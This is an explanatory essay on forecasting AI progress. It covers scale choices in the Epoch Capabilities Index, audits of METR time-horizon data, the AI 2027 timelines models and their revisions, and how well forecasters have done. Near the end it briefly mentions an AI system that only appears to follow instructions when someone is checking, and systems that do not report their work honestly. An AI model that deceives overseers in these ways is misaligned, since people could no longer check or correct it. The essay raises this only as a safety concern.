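The Epoch Capabilities Index has no true zero, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than a score of 130. Its scores also don't correspond to an outside unit, such as hours or dollars, or to a stated amount of real work. Epoch AI says single values mean nothing by themselves, but a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

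*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this. It argues that the size of each step comes from the curve the researchers chose to convert capability into scores. On a logistic curve, raising a score from 88% to 95% takes as much extra capability as raising it from 50% to 73%. On a straight line between 0% and 100%, it takes only about a third as much. Ho and colleagues tried both, and the two curves predicted held-out scores about equally well. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, lists this freedom of choice among the caveats for measuring AI this way.

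We could turn the straight line into an exponential without changing any predicted score. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If we define a new scale that doubles whenever the index rises by five points, and redraw each benchmark's curve to match, growth of 15 points a year becomes a doubling every four months. The steady line on the index and the steep curve of METR's time horizons can therefore describe the same progress, and neither shows whether intelligence itself is growing linearly or exponentially.

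According to the forum post, replacing the logistic curve with another common one would change the overall picture very little. The post describes a larger problem, which is that developers design benchmarks to distinguish the models of their time. If progress slows but new benchmarks respond to smaller and smaller differences in ability, scores could keep rising at the old pace. The method can detect this only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which may be false. If the shapes can differ freely, the scores still rank the models but no longer measure the size of the gaps between them.

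Some findings do not depend on the size of the steps between scores. In September 2024, the reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6, and no model without reasoning beat it until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. Any scale that keeps the models in the same order would show this lead. A forecast that the best model will score 166 in September 2026 can also be useful, because it implies particular scores on known benchmarks. But the scale cannot establish that a rise from 156 to 166 is as large an advance in intelligence as a rise from 146 to 156.

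The estimates should also stay the same when the tests change, much as measurement invariance requires IQ scores to mean the same thing in every generation. According to Stata's glossary, if the model fits perfectly, people's estimated abilities do not depend on which questions they answered. Ho and colleagues repeatedly removed random sets of benchmarks, and the median trend was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as before. They also found that models appeared 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks for which AI companies had published results than on those for which they had not. This difference is less than three months of progress and may be due to chance. The result eases the concern about selective training, but the comparison would not reveal a bias that affects all benchmarks equally.

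A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's models did better than the method predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one about identifying where photographs were taken, and Google's did the reverse. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore separates four abilities and adds scores from groups of people, which gives the scale an outside reference. It finds that AI models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. If that trend continues, AI would pass the top groups on fluid intelligence in 2027 and 2028. However, four of the ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved the dates by months to years.

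### How few systems and sources the forecasts rest on

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones. Costa found that the public data did not support the planned analysis and audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026. They are not a random sample, so the audit's percentages describe Costa's collection and not the whole field.

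Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had compute estimates but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed system released in 2026. A forecast that links compute to time horizon would therefore rest on seven older systems and would not reflect any change in how the newest ones use compute. Forecasts based on release dates avoid this problem because the dates are public.

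Costa also found that 52 of 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, all 52 results may be wrong in the same direction. A constant proportional error would leave the growth rate unchanged, but one that grows as systems improve would distort the forecast. More measurements from METR would not reveal either error. But the 73% probably overstates METR's dominance, since 52 is twice 26, which suggests that Costa counted each system's 50% and 80% time horizons separately.

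The third finding concerns METR's change of task suite in January 2026. Using seven systems measured on both suites, Costa estimated that

log(new time horizon) = constant + 1.206 × log(old time horizon)

The slope would be 1 if the new suite lengthened every time horizon by the same factor. With a slope of 1.206, a doubling of the time horizon on the old suite corresponds to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one, so the same progress looks faster. METR's old doubling time of 165 days for systems released since 2023 becomes about 137 days. METR's new figure is 131 days, which suggests most of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks.

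A forecaster who combines old and new results without converting them would make an even larger error, because changing the suite alone lengthened GPT-5's time horizon by more than half.

Seven systems are too few to estimate this slope precisely. The 95% interval runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the true difference could be very small or twice as large as the estimate. Costa's method also treats the old measurements as exact, which usually makes a slope look smaller than it is.

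In a second comparison, Costa used six systems to link MMLU to MMLU-Pro, a harder version. The slope was 0.98 on a logistic scale but 1.31 for raw percentages. Whether progress looks equally fast on the two tests therefore depends on the scale, as it does for the index.

### Testing the same models on old and new benchmarks

Costa's main remedy is to run a fixed panel of models on both the old and new versions of a test, so that researchers can estimate how the two scales relate before joining the results. To detect a slope between the scales that differs from 1 by 10%, they would need about 23 to 31 shared models, if the noise and the spread of abilities matched those in Costa's data.

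Careful selection can reduce that number. In a simple regression,

uncertainty of the slope = noise / (spread of the old scores × √number of systems)

Doubling the spread therefore improves the estimate as much as testing four times as many models. Testing a mix of weak, average and strong models is much more useful than testing the same number of models with nearly equal scores.

Costa also recommends including open-weight models and retesting them regularly. Researchers can keep exact copies of these models, whereas a company may change or withdraw a closed one. If a saved model's score changes, the cause must be the test or the way researchers ran it. The open-weight models in the audit already have compute estimates, so measuring their time horizons would add up to 35 systems to the seven that have both measures. If several organisations tested the same panel with their own tasks, the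 differences between their results would show how much the measured horizons depend on METR's choices.

A panel of models can link two tests only over the range of ability that both can measure. New tests are needed most when the old ones have become too easy for the best models, and open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones. The newest part of the series, which matters most for a forecast, would therefore still depend on extending the link beyond the models used to estimate it.

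## AI 2027 and the step from a capability curve to a date

Linking old and new tests gives a forecaster a longer series of scores. To predict when an event will happen, the forecaster must also judge which score or task length would bring it about. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company fully automates its programming in early 2027. AI then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at almost every cognitive task, arrives by the end of the year.

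Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. But each added detail makes a story less likely to come true as a whole. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely would have about an 11% chance of all coming true. The model behind the dates is easier to judge than the story.

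### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers, and each copy would finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

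The simpler model in AI 2027 starts from METR's time horizon at 80% success in March 2025 and extends it to the level the forecasters think a superhuman coder needs. The table gives their middle estimates.

| Part of the model | Lifland | Jurkovic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current time horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | Measured |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | Judged from measured rates of 2.5 to 7 months |
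| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | 40% | Judged |
| Required time horizon | 10 years | 1.5 months | Judged |
| Extra time to become cheap and fast enough | 4 months | 4 months | Judged from price trends |
| Lead of internal systems over public ones | 1.2 months | 1.2 months | Judged |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times | 5.5 times | Judged |

A year here means 2,000 hours of work, so Lifland's ten years are 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting value. Reaching that takes 16.3 doublings at 4.5 months each, or 73 months, which gives a date of spring 2031. Jurkovic's 1.5 months are about 250 hours. Reaching that takes 10 doublings, or 45 months, which gives a date at the end of 2028. The two forecasters use the same starting point and doubling time, so the difference of more than two years comes entirely from their judgement of what a superhuman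 coder needs.

Both dates are much earlier if the doublings speed up. In that version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

This gives 37 months for Lifland's required level and 29 for Jurkovic's. Even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 whatever its starting level. This is hyperbolic growth, as in the 1960 population forecast, and it makes the required level matter much less because the curve passes every level by then.

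Lifland and Jurkovic argue that a person who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one, whereas the step from one day to two may be harder. They also point to the faster doubling since 2024. These are reasons to expect some acceleration, but not to choose 10% per doubling over 2% or 20%. After outside feedback, Lifland revised the model in May 2025 to treat the rate of acceleration as uncertain and to make acceleration more likely at longer time horizons.

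The model also assumes that AI will speed up AI research well before it reaches the superhuman level. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the 2025 model with every parameter at its middle value gave January 2027 if doublings got faster and September 2028 if they did not. Without AI's help in research, Lifland's estimates in the table give about mid-2028 and mid-2031 for the same two cases. The assumed help seems to bring the date forward by one and a half to three years, which in some versions of the model is more than the date changes between Lifland's and Jurkovic's required levels.

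### The allowance for real work

Lifland's ten-year threshold includes a large allowance for the difference between METR's tasks and real ones. He thought a time horizon of six months would be enough on the actual work of an AI company. Raising this to ten years on METR's tasks adds 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months to the forecast.

A second model, which Lifland trusts more, estimates such gaps one by one. It starts from the date when AI scores close to the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, and adds the time needed to cross each gap between those problems and a company's real work. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. All the figures are in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

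| Gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI development | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the middle estimates | 42.5 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch was more optimistic than Lifland about longer tasks, where METR's data help most. Its total is higher because it expected the other gaps to take two and a half times as long. The estimates for those gaps rest on much less data. For the feedback gap, Lifland multiplied three guessed ranges and got a range of 0.8 to 45 months.

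*Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* gives FutureSearch's median forecast for superhuman coding as 2032, Lifland's as 2028 and Jurkovic's as 2027. A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance. The paper also warns that forecasting inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. Lifland's overall forecast was 2030, two years later than his 2028 result from the model, because he allowed for factors the model left out.

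*Comments on AI 2027* objects that forecasters who list gaps usually discover new ones after AI has crossed the first set, because people are poor at judging which abilities a task requires. One reply is that the pattern is real, but earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman programming. The distinction is fair, but people have made the same mistake about tasks that once seemed to require general intelligence, such as chess. The row for anything overlooked allows for this mistake, though nobody can measure how much time to add for a gap nobody has noticed.

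### The forecast moves later, then earlier

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model, and its dates for full coding automation moved three to five years later. Most of the change came from better modelling, not new evidence. The old model did not properly account for research getting harder as it advances, and it overestimated how much AI would help before full automation.

Part of the overestimate came from a programming error. Suppose AI multiplies the pace of research by 1.1 today and a superhuman coder would multiply it by 8.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that this error alone brought the median forward by about nine months.

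The new model's main milestone is an automated coder, an AI system that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo lowered his estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months and of the required 80% time horizon from three years to one.

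The next table shows how such choices affect a plain exponential forecast with no acceleration and no help from AI in research.

| Starting time horizon | Required level | Doublings | Months at 4 months each | Months at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 1 year | 7.0 | 28 | 49 |
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 3 years | 8.6 | 34 | 60 |
| 1 hour 10 minutes, at 80% success | 1 year | 10.7 | 43 | 75 |
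| 1 hour 10 minutes, at 80% success | 3 years | 12.3 | 49 | 86 |

Cutting the required level from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds almost four doublings, so the choice of reliability affects the date more than the change in Kokotajlo's requirement does, though the doubling time affects it most.

In this simple calculation, Kokotajlo's new doubling time brings the automated coder about 18 months closer if it requires an 80% time horizon of three years. Lowering the requirement to one year brings it another six months closer, to September 2029, counting from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Kokotajlo's median is more than a year earlier because his model also assumes that doublings speed up and that AI helps. In December he had calculated that his date would move five years later, to 2034, if the doubling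 time stayed constant, or to 2030 if it stayed constant at four months.

The revision also used the same evidence more than once. Opus 4.6 raised the current level and supported the shorter doubling time, and Kokotajlo lowered his requirement because the model had impressed him. Each change may be reasonable by itself, but an unusually good or bad result for one system moves the date a long way when it changes both the curve and the level the curve has to reach.

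### Measuring the speed-up of programmers

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It now gives the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than they would without it.

In a simple version, the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo puts the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table varies only the current uplift.

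| Current uplift | Doublings until 20 | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | 33 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 21 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 13 |

The lowest two values are the ends of METR's estimated range, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The highest is the average from a survey of Anthropic staff, who may overestimate how much the company's product helps them. The forecast arrival of an automated coder varies by more than two and a half years depending on which of these values is used, but raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays it by less than four months. The new method therefore depends much less on the required level, but it starts from a quantity that researchers measure far less well than time horizons.

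A reader of the update pointed out that if AI did 95% of the programming instantly and people did the rest, the work would go 20 times as fast, but the company still could not dismiss its programmers. The group's full model deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every programming task. That may be true, but a trend in speed alone cannot show when AI will be able to do the last few tasks.

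The group's third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder. This agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his parameters for it. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

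### The authors' own grades

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the scenario with what happened in 2025. Progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted, and most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation lagged the prediction. The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which curve the authors use for comparison. Progress was slightly faster than in a typical run of the model with the story's dates, but only 66% as fast as in an erroneous graph the authors had shared.

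The predicted speed-up of AI research was also too high. The AI Futures Project explained that it had published the story before METR's trial, in which AI tools slowed programmers working on open-source projects. Its estimate of AI's usefulness in early 2025 was therefore already wrong when the story was published.

The total also depends on how the grades are averaged. The average over all 15 predictions was 75%, but seven of them concerned compute. Averaging by category gave the lower figure.

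In August 2026 the authors raised their estimate of the pace of progress to between 70% and 90% of the story's pace. They had also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the increase may come from changing which predictions they counted. If progress continued at 75% of the story's pace, coding would be automated in the middle of 2027 instead of at the beginning. At 60%, it would be automated in early 2028.

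Comparing AI 2027's predictions for revenue, benchmark scores and compute with the actual figures can show whether the predicted growth was too fast or too slow, but it cannot test the scenario's link between those figures and automated programming. All three could reach the predicted levels while companies still needed their engineers.

### Evidence that AI research speeds itself up

Anthropic's staff surveys suggest that coding uplift grew from a factor of 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, which is a twelvefold increase in the extra speed, from 0.25 to 3. But the first figure is a median among the heaviest users of the company's programming tool, and the second is a different kind of average for a stronger model. Kokotajlo therefore assumes slower growth than the surveys suggest.

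Research also speeds up by less than programming does. If a project spends half its time on programming and half waiting for experiments to run, making the programming four times as fast makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast. The shortage of computing power for experiments is one reason the December 2025 model predicts less help from AI than the original did.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo doubted that the faster growth in time horizons was the start of an explosive rise. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and reinforcement learning could also explain the faster growth, in which case growth would slow again. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. By April 2026, new results had continued the fast trend, and he moved his forecast earlier. Four months without a slowdown are not enough to show which explanation is right.

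The most dramatic part of *AI 2027* comes after programmers become unnecessary. From then on, progress depends more on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The group asks whether better taste would let each generation of AI systems improve its successor faster than the one before, if computing power and programming stayed the same.

Whether better research taste alone can cause an intelligence explosion depends on how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes compared with the one before. In the 2025 model, each took about 70% as long. If the first took six months, infinitely many would fit into 20 months. In the middle case of the December model, each takes 20% longer than the last, so ten doublings would take 13 years from the same six-month start. More computing power would shorten this, but then better taste would not be the only cause.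 The doublings still get faster in 38% of the December model's simulations, so it leaves the question open.

Brendan Halstead, who joined the August forecast, cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert researchers on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. If this holds for ordinary research, AI could improve quickly once coding is automated. But these tasks do not cover questions whose answers nobody can check for months, and much of a researcher's judgement concerns such questions.

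### Two opposite objections to extending the curve

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, do not forecast when it will arrive. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that a straight line that has held for years often continues for another year or two. But they object that nobody knows which height on the graph matters. For example, a developer may be able to predict a model's perplexity, a measure closely related to its loss, but not how well a model with that perplexity will play chess.

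A time horizon is easier to interpret than perplexity because it describes tasks that people do. This makes the objection weaker for programming, where a company can at least compare the tasks with its own projects. But the gap between Lifland's ten years and Jurkovic's six weeks shows that the objection still applies to programming to some extent. It remains strong for the dangers that most concern Yudkowsky and Soares, since no task length marks the point at which an AI system could overpower humanity.

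Ege Erdil's Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint. Erdil thinks people who extrapolate from current uses of AI will greatly underestimate its effects, because most of its future value will come from tasks it cannot yet do. He cites a 2016 table of AI's important abilities that did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. But he accepts that trends often predict progress well on tasks that AI can already do at a basic level.

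Erdil's main example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years. According to Erdil, the estimate assumes that language models could affect about 20% of work and that automating 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work, would be cost-effective. Lower costs would make those tasks about 18% more productive, so total output would rise by about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable for a better version of 2024's language models. But new abilities would change the share of affected work, which Acemoglu holds fixed.

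Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, as Kurzweil's did. Finding learning algorithms as good as the brain's might take up to 10^45 computer operations in total, a limit based on how much computation evolution could have performed. He treats each tenfold step up to that limit as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If developers have already used 10^30 operations and use 1,000 times as many by 2030, they will have covered three of the remaining 15 steps, for a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the reasoning, then says the true chance should be significantly higher because developers have options that evolution lacked.

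This method can at least include abilities that no benchmark yet measures. But the 20% comes mainly from assuming that all the steps are equally likely, and there is little evidence for that assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares would object to this method, as they would to a trend line, because it requires knowing how much is enough.

### When judgement does better or worse than a trend

People can also forecast AI by weighing whatever evidence they have, without assuming a particular curve, but these forecasts can be far off. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned an early forecasting contest on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best system then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by mid-2022, but the best score reached 50%. Extrapolating a trend would have helped little, because the benchmark was only a few months old when they made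 their forecasts.

A larger survey asked 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
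| Cybench: computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most benchmarks but missed badly on Cybench. Epoch AI thinks one reason is that some of them relied on their judgment that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Extending the trend would have helped less with revenue. The starting figure was out of date, but even from the correct $6.4 billion, the usual assumption that revenue doubles or triples each year would have given at most $19 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

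In one-year forecasts, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so a good one-year record does not show whose long-range date to trust. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Erdil disagree less about future benchmark scores than about what those scores mean for human-level AI. Erdil has criticized cautious forecasts, but he has also argued that human-level AI is decades away.

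Judgement about distant events can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, technology alone can't easily explain a gap of 69 years. The respondents may have thought of laws, costs and customers when asked about occupations, or they may not have compared the two questions. Wording affects a trend forecast less because its measure is fixed in advance, but it matters again when someone uses the trend to date human-level AI.

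Judgement is most useful for asking what else would have to happen before a prediction could come true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI more precisely, works out what progress before 2027 would make it likely, and puts its chance of coming true at about 6%. A capability curve can show whether AI is on course for a certain score, but not whether enough time remains for the other steps the prediction requires.

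### What stays open if the curve holds

If time horizons keep doubling every four months and an automated coder arrives in 2028, companies could produce software with far less human work. That would not determine how much more software they would produce, how many programmers would lose their jobs, or who would receive the savings. Customers might want much more software, or progress might be delayed by experiments, factories and approvals that automated coding does not speed up.

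A time horizon also doesn't measure what an AI system aims to do. Two systems could complete equally long tasks even if one followed its instructions and the other only appeared to follow them when someone was checking. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company's safety researchers cannot tell which kind they have because they cannot yet interpret the system's internal workings. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that abilities often appear faster than experts expect, leaving safety measures behind. Halstead raises the opposite possibility, that poor alignment will slow progress. If companies cannot rely on a system to report its work honestly, they will still need people to check it, and coding uplift may grow more slowly than the system's abilities.

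The curve would also look the same whichever company or country had the best system. AI 2027 put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but by early 2026 its authors estimated that the top American companies were at most two months apart. The story was nearly right about China, which was about seven months behind the frontier instead of the predicted six. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors found no sign of this. These differences matter for safety because a company with a long lead can delay a release and stay ahead, while one with a two-month lead may not be able to.

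Finally, people can change the trend in response to it. The original forecast assumed that neither governments nor companies would deliberately slow AI development. Later versions were less clear about this, and their authors did not all make the same assumption. Since August 2026, all their forecasts have been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. If an automated coder arrives late because companies stopped training their best models, as they did in the pauses of 2026, the delay does not count against these forecasts, but anyone who read them as predictions of the actual date will have been wrong.

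The authors are also trying to influence the pace of development. The AI Futures Project published proposals for slowing American AI development in August 2026, and Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Like von Foerster in 1960, they have forecast an outcome that they hope people will act to prevent. Their forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, which makes it clearer but harder to test, because if people do slow development, nobody can observe how fast it would otherwise have gone.
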